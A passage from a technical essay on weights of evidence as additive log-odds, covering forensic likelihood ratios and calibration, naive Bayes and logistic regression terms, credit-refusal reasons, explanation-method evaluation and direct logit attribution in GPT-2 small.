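The two ratios can differ because a proposition such as "someone else left the blood" is a mixture of scenarios, and each scenario's weight depends on a juror's prior beliefs. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unrelated people share a DNA profile with the suspect, and that his brother has a 1 in 4 chance of sharing it. For a juror who rules out the brother, a match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Another juror thinks that if the suspect is innocent, there is a 1% chance that the brother did it. For her, the probability of a match with an innocent suspect is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about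 0.0035, and the ratio is 287. If she put the chance at 10%, the ratio would be 39. So the expert can fully follow the rule of leaving the prior to the court only when the findings are equally probable under all the alternatives.

Jurors and experts may also prefer different models. A textbook treatment of the glass example assumes that measurements from any one pane follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00004, but the data are compatible with other curves. Lund and Iyer want experts to state what they would count as a reasonable model, calculate the ratio across the whole range of such models, and repeat this with stricter and looser criteria. They don't think it is enough to list the assumptions behind a single answer, because readers can't tell from the list how much the answer would change under other assumptions.

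Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the main objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must use their own ratio, and they know of nobody who has recommended otherwise. An expert explains how she reached her figure, the other side cross-examines her, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it. They also deny that her ratio could deviate from a true one, since a probability describes a state of knowledge and no true ratio exists. They consider sensitivity analysis good practice, but say that courts already explore an expert's assumptions and that it is mostly the order of magnitude that matters in evaluating evidence. They were worried about the effects of the criticism, which had come up in an Australian court case eleven days after publication. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight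 of Forensic Evidence*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper, also criticize the claim that Bayesian theory does not support experts in reporting the ratio.

Both sides therefore agree that the jury has the last word. They disagree about how much the expert's choices matter, and a formula from Brümmer (2011), in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, lets us put numbers on that. Suppose a suspect and a perpetrator share a trait, and n of the L people in a database have it. The likelihood ratio is

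(a + b + L + 1) / (a + n + 1)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary people with and without the trait, and they represent what the analyst believed before looking at the database. The added 1 counts the suspect, who is also known to have the trait. Statisticians have three standard ways of expressing no prior opinion, which are to set both a and b to 1, to ½ or to almost 0. If nobody in a database of 100 people has the trait, these choices give likelihood ratios of 51.5, 68 and 101.

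For a single trait, that is the same order of magnitude, as Gittelson and colleagues would expect. But if the analyst adds the logarithms for ten such traits, the same choice shifts every term in the same direction, and the highest combined ratio is about 840 times the lowest. A shared error can grow even larger in a model that adds hundreds of terms.

An expert could instead give the court a range of ratios. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, think this is a mistake because a court cannot combine a range with its prior odds to reach a decision. For each hypothesis, they average the probability of the findings over all plausible values of the unknown quantities, then divide one average by the other. This gives a single ratio that is more cautious when data are scarce. In an experiment with training recordings from only three speakers, the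 standard method of plugging in best estimates gave overconfident ratios, and their method led to fewer wrong decisions. The difference was much smaller with ten speakers.

### Multiplying dependent evidence

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the court that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and that the chance of two was this number squared, or about 1 in 73 million. Squaring is correct only if the first death leaves the risk of a second unchanged. But siblings share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby to cot death may well face a higher risk of losing another. If that risk were 1 in 100, for example, the chance of two deaths would be 1 in 854,300, about 85 times the figure the jury heard.

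The figure also broke the rule about two propositions, because it gave the probability of the deaths if they were natural and nothing to compare it with. Mothers who murder two of their babies are also extremely rare. The Royal Statistical Society protested publicly in 2001, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

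DNA analysts also multiply likelihood ratios, but with better reason, because they choose places in the genome, called loci, that people inherit separately. A DNA profile records which variants a person carries at these loci. If a proportion p of people carry a variant, a match on it has a likelihood ratio of 1/p. However, a suspect and the true perpetrator may come from the same population and share distant ancestors. If the suspect carries a rare variant, that suggests the variant is more common in his population than in the database, so another man from there is more likely to carry it.

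Brümmer gives a correction for a simplified profile in which each locus has only two states, following David Balding's 2005 textbook on DNA evidence:

likelihood ratio = 1 / ((1 − θ)p + θ)

The number θ measures how far the frequencies in the suspect's population may differ from those in the database, and Balding recommends values between 1% and 5%. With θ at 3%, a match on a variant that 10% of people carry has a likelihood ratio of 7.9 instead of 10. For a variant that 1% carry, the ratio drops from 100 to 25, and no variant, however rare, can have a ratio above 1/θ, or about 33. For matches at ten loci, each on a variant that 10% carry, the combined ratio falls from 10 billion to about 920 million.

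This correction deals with dependence between two people at one locus. The model still treats the loci as independent, so the logarithms add up exactly with or without the correction. One total is about eleven times the other, but an analyst could not tell from the addition which to use.

### Calibration and its cost

A single likelihood ratio can't be right or wrong in the way a verdict can, because even a good method will sometimes favour the false hypothesis. With many cases whose truth is known, though, we can check whether ratios of each size turn up as often as they should. Suppose a voice-comparison system often gives a log ratio of 2 in favour of "same speaker". If 2 is the right weight, the system should produce that value e², or 7.4, times as often for pairs of recordings from the same speaker as for pairs from different speakers. Noé and colleagues define calibration by this condition.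 A set of log ratios is perfectly calibrated if every value λ in it satisfies

log [f₁(λ) / f₂(λ)] = λ

where f₁(λ) is how often the system outputs λ when the first hypothesis is true and f₂(λ) how often it does so when the second is true. In other words, the log ratio of the log ratio is the log ratio itself.

If we doubled every output of a calibrated system, it would still separate speakers equally well, because the pairs would stay in the same order. But a log ratio of 4 would turn up only 7.4 times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs, when it should turn up 55 times as often. A system that always outputs 0 is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no information about whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

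Calibration also limits how often strong evidence can mislead. Noé and colleagues prove that if calibrated log ratios are normally distributed with mean μ under one hypothesis, they are normally distributed with mean −μ under the other, and both distributions have variance 2μ. About 16% of the log ratios favour the wrong hypothesis when μ is 2, and about 2% do when μ is 8. If a system's log ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 8, but one in six favours the wrong hypothesis, the system is overstating its evidence.

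Forensic researchers usually measure performance by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed it in 2006, and *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* follows its spread from speaker verification to forensic work. For a system that compares voices, with LR as the likelihood ratio in favour of "same speaker", the formula is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

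A perfect system would give infinite ratios to same-speaker pairs and ratios of 0 to different-speaker pairs, and its cost would be 0. An uninformative system gives every pair a ratio of 1. Each logarithm is then log₂ 2 = 1, so the cost is also 1. If a system's cost is above 1, a court would be better off without it.

The penalty grows as the ratio more strongly favors the wrong answer. A same-speaker pair with a ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the sum that is averaged over same-speaker pairs, while a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7 and a ratio of one in a million adds 19.9. For comparison, Ghatpande and colleagues reached a Cllr of 0.325 when they combined several systems to judge whether two Japanese blog posts of about 1,000 characters had the same author.

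The Cllr can be high because a system separates the two kinds of pair poorly or because it misstates the strength of its evidence. To tell these apart, researchers calculate the lowest Cllr they could get by changing the outputs without changing their order. The difference between this and the actual Cllr is due to poor calibration. Morrison (2021, *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*) warns that the usual algorithm for this is fitted to the test data. He recommends calibrating with a simple model on one set of data and testing on another.

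### A voice comparison that adds up

BA-LR (binary-attribute-based likelihood ratio) compares two recordings and adds up the evidence that the same person is speaking in both. In *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed start with a neural network trained to tell about 6,000 speakers apart. The network turns a recording into 256 numbers, many of them zero. The researchers replace each nonzero number with 1 and discard the positions that are always zero. This leaves 205 attributes, each either present in a recording or absent from it.

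Three quantities describe an attribute, two of them borrowed from DNA analysis:

- **Typicality** is how common the attribute is among speakers. Two recordings that share a rare attribute are stronger evidence for a single speaker than two that share a common one.
- **Drop-out** is the probability that the attribute is missing from a recording although other recordings of the same person have it. The more often this happens, the less a mismatch counts against a single speaker.
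- **Drop-in** is the probability that the network detects the attribute by mistake, for instance because of noise. The researchers set it at 0.26 times the typicality, the factor that worked best on their training data.

If both recordings have the attribute, its likelihood ratio is

(1 + d²) / (T × (1 − D + d)²)

where T is the typicality, D the drop-out and d the drop-in. With a drop-out of 0.3, a shared attribute that 10% of speakers have gets a ratio of 19, and one that half of them have gets a ratio of 3. Other formulas cover attributes that are absent from both recordings or present in only one. The system then adds the logarithms of the 205 ratios, on the assumption that the attributes are independent.

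The formula for these terms only approximates a weight of evidence. Its numerator should be the probability that both recordings have the attribute if one person made them, but it is always greater than 1. The numerator also ignores drop-out, which appears only in the denominator, so a match counts as stronger evidence when the network often misses the attribute. Raising the drop-out from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the first ratio from 19 to 36.

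It is also unclear what the attributes are, since the network found them by itself. In *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each attribute from 88 acoustic measurements, such as pitch. The trees were right 60% to 97% of the time on the training data, and did best on the rarest attributes. In *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, Millot, Ponchard and colleagues instead predicted traits of the speaker from the attributes. They identified gender correctly in 86% of recordings, but age group in only 45% and type of voice (creaky, breathy or ordinary) in 49%, where guessing would give 33%.

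Several attributes seem to carry information about gender, which is a problem for the independence assumption. Two men with different voices tend to share all the attributes that mark a male voice, and BA-LR counts each of these matches as a separate piece of evidence.

### The test on Dutch recordings

Ben-Amor and colleagues tested BA-LR on NFI-FRIDA, a Dutch collection of recorded telephone conversations of 302 men. Three devices recorded the same speech: a headset microphone; a distant microphone, used to imitate a poor recording of a police interview; and a real police system for intercepting calls. Some conversations took place indoors, in silence or with radio noise, and others on a quiet or busy street.

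The researchers compared three versions of the system. The first is the raw sum. The second, global calibration, multiplies the raw sum by one number and adds another, both fitted to recordings of other speakers from the same collection. The third gives each attribute its own weight, fitted by a form of logistic regression that sets many of the weights to zero. The table also gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs at the same rate as it wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs. Global calibration doesn't change the equal error rate because it keeps the pairs in the same order.

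| Recording | Cllr, raw sum | Cllr, global calibration | Cllr, reweighted | Equal error, raw | Equal error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, indoors, silent | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 1.87% |
| Headset, indoors, noisy | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.22% | 1.83% |
| Headset, calm street | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.078 | 0.96% | 1.2% |
| Headset, busy street | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.43% | 0.5% |
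| Distant microphone, silent | 1.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.07% | 2.37% |
| Distant microphone, noisy | 8.26 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 4.27% | 2.82% |
| Intercepted call, indoors, silent | 8.78 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 10.05% | 7.31% |
| Intercepted call, indoors, noisy | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 10.72% | 7.18% |
| Intercepted call, calm street | 10.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 11.2% | 7.84% |
| Intercepted call, busy street | 10.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 12.61% | 7.59% |

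These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers tried fifteen random splits of the speakers and published only the best result for each type of recording.

Even so, on every recording from the distant microphone and the intercepted calls, the raw sum did worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives no evidence either way. Most of the error came from misstating the strength of the evidence rather than failing to tell speakers apart. On intercepted calls from a calm street, the raw sum had a Cllr of 10.2, while the lowest possible without reordering the pairs was 0.41. Scaling and shifting the sum was enough to lower its Cllr to 0.45.

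Ben-Amor and colleagues blame the poor calibration on dependence between attributes, a training set with little Dutch in it, and differences in speaker population and recording conditions. The table suggests that recording conditions matter most for the intercepted calls. For headset recordings of the same kind of conversation in the same calm street, the raw sum had a cost of only 0.64. An attribute that is detectable on a headset may be lost on a phone line, but BA-LR still used the drop-out rates from its training data.

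Conditions can't fully explain the miscalibration, because the raw sum was also far from calibrated on the headset, where the lowest possible Cllr was between 0.01 and 0.04. The choice of population may have contributed. All the Dutch speakers are men, so an attribute that marks a male voice does almost nothing to distinguish them, but BA-LR weights a match on it by how informative it would be in the training population.

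Reweighting helped most on the worst recordings. On intercepted calls from a calm street, it kept 128 of the 205 attributes and cut the equal error rate from 11.2% to 7.84%. A conventional neural system that compares whole voice profiles had an error rate of 9.53% on the same calls, although it had no Dutch recordings to learn from. On the headset recordings, reweighting raised the equal error rate every time, perhaps because the weights fitted chance patterns in the training pairs.

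All three versions are exact sums. For any pair of recordings, someone could list the attributes by the size of their terms, and those terms would add up to the whole output, once the constant in the two calibrated versions is included. This is true of the raw version even on intercepted calls, where its total is worse than useless as evidence. Premise 2 can therefore hold exactly even when premise 3 fails.

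Calibrating the total doesn't determine how much each term contributes either. On the silent headset recordings, global calibration and reweighting did about equally well, with costs of 0.08 and 0.10. Global calibration rescales every term by the same factor, so all 205 attributes still contribute and their ranking doesn't change. Reweighting sets the contributions of 73 of them to zero. The test on known speakers checks only the totals, and on these recordings it gives little reason to prefer one set of contributions to the other.

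## Classifiers whose log-odds are sums by design

Naive Bayes and logistic regression compute their log-odds by adding up one term for each feature, so premise 2 holds exactly. Premise 4 also holds exactly, because dropping a term changes the log-odds by exactly that term. If the terms are still not evidence, premise 3 must be false.

### Two sums that look alike

Naive Bayes applies Bayes' rule and assumes that the features are conditionally independent given the class, as BA-LR assumes of its voice attributes. The probability of the whole input under each class is then a product, and taking logarithms gives

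log-odds of c over c′ = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + sum over features of log [P(feature | c) / P(feature | c′)]

The program estimates each ratio separately, for instance by counting how often a word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Each term is the weight of evidence that its feature would have if it were the only one observed.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the features arise. It assumes only that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features:

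log-odds of c over c′ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Logistic regression fits all the coefficients together, choosing those that make the observed classes most probable. A coefficient w is the change in the log-odds when its feature x rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so the term wx is adjusted for the other features.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression can have different terms even when there is only one feature. Suppose 60% of spam and 20% of other mail contains a link. Naive Bayes gives a link log 3 = 1.10 and the absence of a link log (0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69. Logistic regression, with a link coded as 1 and its absence as 0, gives 1.79 and 0. Its constant is 0.69 lower, so both models assign every email the same log-odds. The terms differ because naive Bayes measures the effect of a link relative to not knowing whether the email has one, while logistic regression measures it relative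 to an email without one.

The zero point can matter even more for measurements. If a coefficient is 0.8 per degree Celsius, a patient's temperature of 39 °C contributes 31.2 to the log-odds. If the same temperature is recorded as 2 degrees above normal, it contributes 1.6, and the other 29.6 becomes part of the constant.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) treats the terms of both classifiers as the true importance of the features and uses them to score other explanation methods on 20 datasets. These methods include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on random variations of one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. In some cases, their feature rankings correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with the ranking given by the terms. This doesn't necessarily mean that LIME and SHAP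 were wrong. The scores also depended heavily on how the data were rescaled, especially for logistic regression, as one would expect if the terms depend on where zero lies.

### The same feature twice

Suppose 90% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom, and 10% of other patients do. The symptom has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a weight of log 9 = 2.197. Now suppose the database mistakenly records the symptom in two columns, each containing +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent.

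Naive Bayes adds 2.197 to the log-odds twice, once for each column. For a patient who had an even chance of the disease beforehand, it gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%, when the correct probability is 90%. Each term is the correct weight for its column alone, but the two columns together should add only 2.197.

Logistic regression gets the total right, but the data don't determine how it is split between the two columns. Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 2.197 gives a patient the same log-odds. For example, the pair could be 5 and −2.803, which makes the second column look like evidence against the disease. Most software also penalizes large coefficients. A penalty on their squares is smallest when the split is even, while a penalty on their absolute values is the same for every split without a negative coefficient. The credit a column receives can therefore depend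 on which penalty the software uses.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses duplicated features to test another measure, the weight a feature adds once all the others are known. Each copy gets zero because the other already contains its information. If we add the copies one at a time, the first gets all the weight, and averaging over the two orders gives each copy half.

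| Method | First column | Second column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 2.197 | 2.197 | 4.394 |
| Logistic regression, one possible fit | 5.000 | −2.803 | 2.197 |
| Logistic regression, even split | 1.099 | 1.099 | 2.197 |
| Weight given the other column | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight averaged over both orders | 1.099 | 1.099 | 2.197 |

The strange fit still satisfies premise 4. Changing only the first column from +1 to −1 would lower that model's log-odds by 10, even though no patient in the database has the resulting record.

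Features rarely duplicate each other exactly, but they often overlap. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records with six groups of features and measured each group's information value, which is its average weight among people who defaulted minus its average weight among those who did not. The groups' separate values added up to 4.56, but the whole record had a value of only 2.51. The instalment debt group had a value of 0.68 by itself and 0.01 once the rest of the record was known.

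### Scorecards and reasons for refusal

A credit scorecard combines the two kinds of term. It sorts each characteristic of an applicant into bands and assigns each band a weight of evidence, based on how common the band is among people who repaid compared with people who defaulted. A logistic regression then fits one coefficient for each characteristic. A band's points are its weight times the coefficient, rescaled to convenient numbers. If a lender wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment, one unit of log-odds is worth 20 / ln 2 = 28.9 points, and a band with a weight of −0.8 and a coefficient of 0.6 lowers the applicant's score by 14 points.

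If the characteristics were conditionally independent, every coefficient would be close to 1 and the scorecard would amount to naive Bayes. Two copies of one characteristic would get coefficients that add up to 1. The coefficients correct for overlap, but only across applicants as a whole. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that using 85% of a credit limit gets the same weight whether the applicant has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments.

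In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. For example, the lender must name the age of the applicant's car if that was a principal reason.

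*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to two aims, discouraging discrimination and showing applicants where they fell short. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms, and in 2026 the rules were revised, but neither change removed the duty.

To find the principal reasons, a lender has to decide what to compare the applicant's points with. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) prints a scorecard that starts at 385 points and adds or subtracts points for each band. Take an applicant in the lowest band for three of its characteristics:

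| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry | −3 | 21 | 0.3 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Average age of accounts | −13 | 8 | −0.1 | 21 | 12.9 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | −13 | 8 | −0.2 | 21 | 12.8 |

Of these three, the recent inquiry is the main reason for refusal if we compare with the maximum, but the least important if we compare with the average. About 81% of people are in the lowest band for inquiries, so almost everyone, including most of those who get a loan, falls far short of the maximum there.

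Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, but comparing with the maximum points would not give such results for this applicant.

The same choice arises with models that are not sums. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair and colleagues (2022) compare a refused applicant with an approved profile and use Shapley values to divide the gap in log-odds among the features. In their example, the approved profile takes the 75th percentile of every feature. For an applicant with a predicted default risk of 29.4%, above the 25% limit, length of credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and recent inquiries for about 31%. Shanklin and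 colleagues note that Nair's group worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

Sudjianto and Burakov used a simulation to measure how much the choice of reference group affects the main reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 most similar people who had narrowly passed. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true default risks, while keeping the same reference group, changed it for only about 7%.

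In the most pronounced case of this kind, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their revolving credit. In the comparison with the random group, which used just as much of its credit, late payment contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and other features partly offset it. In the comparison with the similar group, in which everyone had paid late at some point, credit use contributed 1.14 and late payment only 0.61. Each list adds up to the whole gap, so the sums give no reason to prefer one list over the other.

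### Weights of evidence for other classifiers

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues aim to explain classifiers in weights of evidence even when their log-odds aren't sums by design. Their method runs the classifier on a set of examples and fits a second model to estimate how probable each feature value is within each predicted class. Where possible, this model takes into account the features already considered, as the chain rule requires. Otherwise it uses the naive Bayes assumption, which again counts duplicated features twice.

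To keep the explanation short, a user can combine features into groups that each get a single weight. When the method rules out classes in stages, it looks at each stage for a set of classes that includes the predicted class and has strong evidence in its favour. A penalty steers it towards keeping about half of the remaining classes, so explaining a prediction among a thousand classes would take about ten steps.

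The second model is trained on the classifier's predictions, not the true labels. If the classifier tends to label feverish patients as flu cases, fever gets a positive weight, whether or not those patients have flu. A feature that the classifier doesn't use can also get a weight if it tends to accompany one that the classifier does use. The weights are therefore evidence about which label the classifier gave, but not necessarily about the disease, and changing a feature that has a weight might not change the label.

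In a test with artificial data, the estimated weights got closer to the true weights as the number of examples grew. But both the classifier and the second model were naive Bayes, so the test could not show what happens when features depend on each other.

The researchers also watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the method. They chose the ten at random from 41 survey respondents. The participants had between 1 and 20 years of experience but rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7 on average. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they thought aloud as they answered questions about a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features.

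Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions in which the priors mattered, perhaps because the charts displayed them. Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. Seven of the ten correctly explained why the classifier had rejected certain categories, using the explanations in stages. They switched between single features and groups of features, with no clear preference.

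The study had no comparison group given a different kind of explanation, and none of the participants worked on their own models. The study suggests that practitioners can learn to read such charts in an afternoon, but the participants' answers could not show whether the charts were accurate.

### Weighing the explanations themselves

Researchers can also use weight of evidence to judge other explanation methods. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that certain features are the relevant ones for a prediction. The researchers run LIME or SHAP many times on the same input and count how often the method picks exactly those features.

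Suppose the hypothesis names two features. Each could be relevant or not, so the prior probability that both are relevant is 1/4, and the prior odds are 1 to 3. If 40 of 50 runs pick exactly this pair, Conti and colleagues set the posterior odds at 4 to 1, and the weight is log(4 × 3) ≈ 2.48. The weight is infinite if all 50 runs pick the pair and minus infinity if none do.

They first took their hypothesis from history: sex and ticket class decided who survived the sinking of the Titanic. LIME supported it to some degree for all 50 passengers, with an infinite weight for 27 of them. SHAP gave the same result on every run for a given passenger, so its weight was infinite for 23 passengers and minus infinity for the other 27. SHAP's negative results need not be errors, since a model may rely on age for a particular child even if sex and class matter most overall.

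In a second experiment, three features determined the correct class and seven others were noisy mixtures of those three. When there was little noise, the features LIME selected matched the classifier's own ranking much better than they matched the original three. The classifier relied on the near-copies, as a logistic regression may when a column appears twice. With more noise, the classifier relied on the original features instead.

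The researchers had no outside standard, so they took the hypothesis from the method's own average result. On a diabetes dataset and a customer dataset, SHAP got an infinite weight in all 50 cases and LIME in 5. The researchers prove that the weight tends to infinity as the runs become more alike.

By the same theorem, a program that always picked the same irrelevant feature would also get an infinite weight. Repeated runs show how random the method is, but they are not new observations of whether a feature is relevant. The two probabilities also do not match, because the prior covers every case in which the named features are relevant, whether or not others are, while the posterior counts only runs that pick exactly those features. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact match may be too strict and suggest giving credit for partial matches. The measure is a useful score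 for consistency, but it does not meet the requirements a forensic scientist would set for a likelihood ratio.

### The case for adding in probability

Weights of evidence require log-odds, but people who read a model's output usually think in probabilities. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that this makes logistic coefficients misleading. In their example, Alice has a risk of 0.10, Bob has a risk of 0.25, and 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. Both learn that one more unit of some feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. The extra unit raises Alice's risk to 0.357, which is still low-risk, and Bob's to 0.625, which is high-risk. Neither could easily have worked this out from the coefficient.

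Their remedy is to replace the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

probability = ½ + log-odds / 5.2

This line has the smallest squared error of all such lines. The model needs no retraining, and each term is converted to percentage points. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31 for both Alice and Bob, unless the total reaches 0 or 1.

To test whether this helps, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan and analysed 36 responses. Participants saw the coefficients of small models with two features, without being told the model type, and predicted how the output would change when one feature changed. They predicted the direction of the change slightly better with the straight-line models (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 16 percentage points) and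 the size of the change much better (23 to 50 points). Even so, most said that neither kind of model was easier to use.

The result is strong evidence that even specialists find it hard to convert log-odds into probabilities in their heads. It doesn't show that log-odds are a poor scale for evidence, because the questions asked for changes in probability, and only the straight-line models are additive in probability.

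The straight line ranked borrowers almost as well as the original models, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. It also turns every risk below about 7% into 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%. On data from the lender Lending Club, this happened to about 80% of predictions for two of the models. The researchers advise against the method where the difference between 97% and 99.99% matters.

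Terms in percentage points also have the weakness Good found in measuring support by the rise in probability. The same rise of 0.31 multiplies Alice's odds by 6.3 and Bob's by 3.8.

An earlier paper, *Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022), takes the idea further. Its model calculates a separate risk for each group of features, such as payment history or debt, and reports a weighted average of these risks, so each group's share of the total is easy to read. But an average can never exceed its highest part, however many groups agree. If three groups each indicate a risk of 80%, their average is 80%. If the groups were independent and the risk was 50% to begin with, each would multiply the odds by 4, and the three together would bring the risk to 98.5%.

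## Splitting a transformer's logits among its components

Naive Bayes calculates its log-odds by adding one term for each input feature. A transformer's layers instead compare, multiply and threshold their inputs. But every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the step from the stream to the logits is almost linear. Direct logit attribution uses these two facts to give each component a share of the log-odds.

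### Deriving the sum

Let s be the final stream at the end of the sentence about the milk. It is the sum of the embedding and all the components' outputs:

s = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

Here e is the embedding of the last token, each h is the output of a head, and each m is the output of an MLP layer.

RMSNorm then divides s by its root mean square, r. Since r depends on the whole stream, no component has its own r. Researchers therefore run the model, record r and treat it as a fixed number. Dividing s by r is then the same as dividing each component's output by r and adding the results.

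Let d be the unembedding column for "Mary" minus the column for "John", with RMSNorm's learned factors multiplied in. The log-odds are the dot product of s and d, divided by r. Since s is a sum, so is the dot product:

log-odds of "Mary" over "John" = e·d/r + h₁·d/r + h₂·d/r + … + m₁·d/r + m₂·d/r + …

Suppose a tiny model has one head, one MLP layer and a stream of two numbers, and d is (1, −2). The final stream in the table below is (7, 1), so r = √((7² + 1²) / 2) = 5.

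| Part | Output | Output · d | Divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Head | (5, −1) | 7 | 1.4 |
| MLP layer | (1, 2) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Final stream | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |

The head pushes towards "Mary" by 1.4, the MLP layer pushes towards "John" by 0.6, and the embedding makes up the rest.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and adds a learned bias after the scaling. We can subtract the mean separately for each output, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the whole operation is a linear map plus a constant once we hold the scale fixed. The constant belongs to no component, but it can be large. In GPT-2 small it favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, according to *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting such models.

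Many models also have biases in their attention and MLP layers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) leaves these out of its decomposition because they are the same for every input. Their contributions to the logits still vary a little, because a bias inside the stream is divided by r, which differs from prompt to prompt.

The sum is an identity for the run in which r was recorded. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* checked this on two models of three to four billion parameters, and the terms added up to the models' own log-odds with an average error of less than 0.05. The error is probably due to rounding, since the models ran in a low-precision number format. The paper calls the result an accounting identity and does not treat it as a test of its explanation. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) instead calls the fixed scale an approximation.

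Splitting the log-odds that the model produced requires no approximation, provided we keep the biases. But the head's 1.4 only approximates how much the log-odds would fall without the head, because removing it would also change r and the outputs of later components that use the head's output. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as a head's direct effect plus an indirect effect through everything the model computes afterwards, and direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect.

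### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The study used sentences like the one about the milk, made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the log-odds of the right name over the repeated one averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

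To find the heads that act directly on the output, they replaced what each head sent to the logits, one head at a time, with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured the change in the log-odds. Unlike direct logit attribution, this method compares a head's output with its output in another sentence rather than with zero, and it lets the MLP layers along the way respond to the change. Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had large effects.

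| Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Direct push | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Towards the right name | Attend to the right name and copy it |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Against the right name | Attend to the right name and write against it |

Wang and colleagues call the first group name movers. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they simulated each head attending to a single name and multiplied the result by the unembedding. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On the same test with the sign reversed, the two opposing heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the opposing heads lower the model's confidence, so that it makes fewer confident mistakes.

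Four earlier heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are essential to the task but act mainly through the name movers rather than the direct path. They attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name. We could still multiply each head's output by the unembedding to get a number. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that such numbers measure a side effect when a component works mainly through later ones, and that reading them as the component's function produces illusory interpretations.

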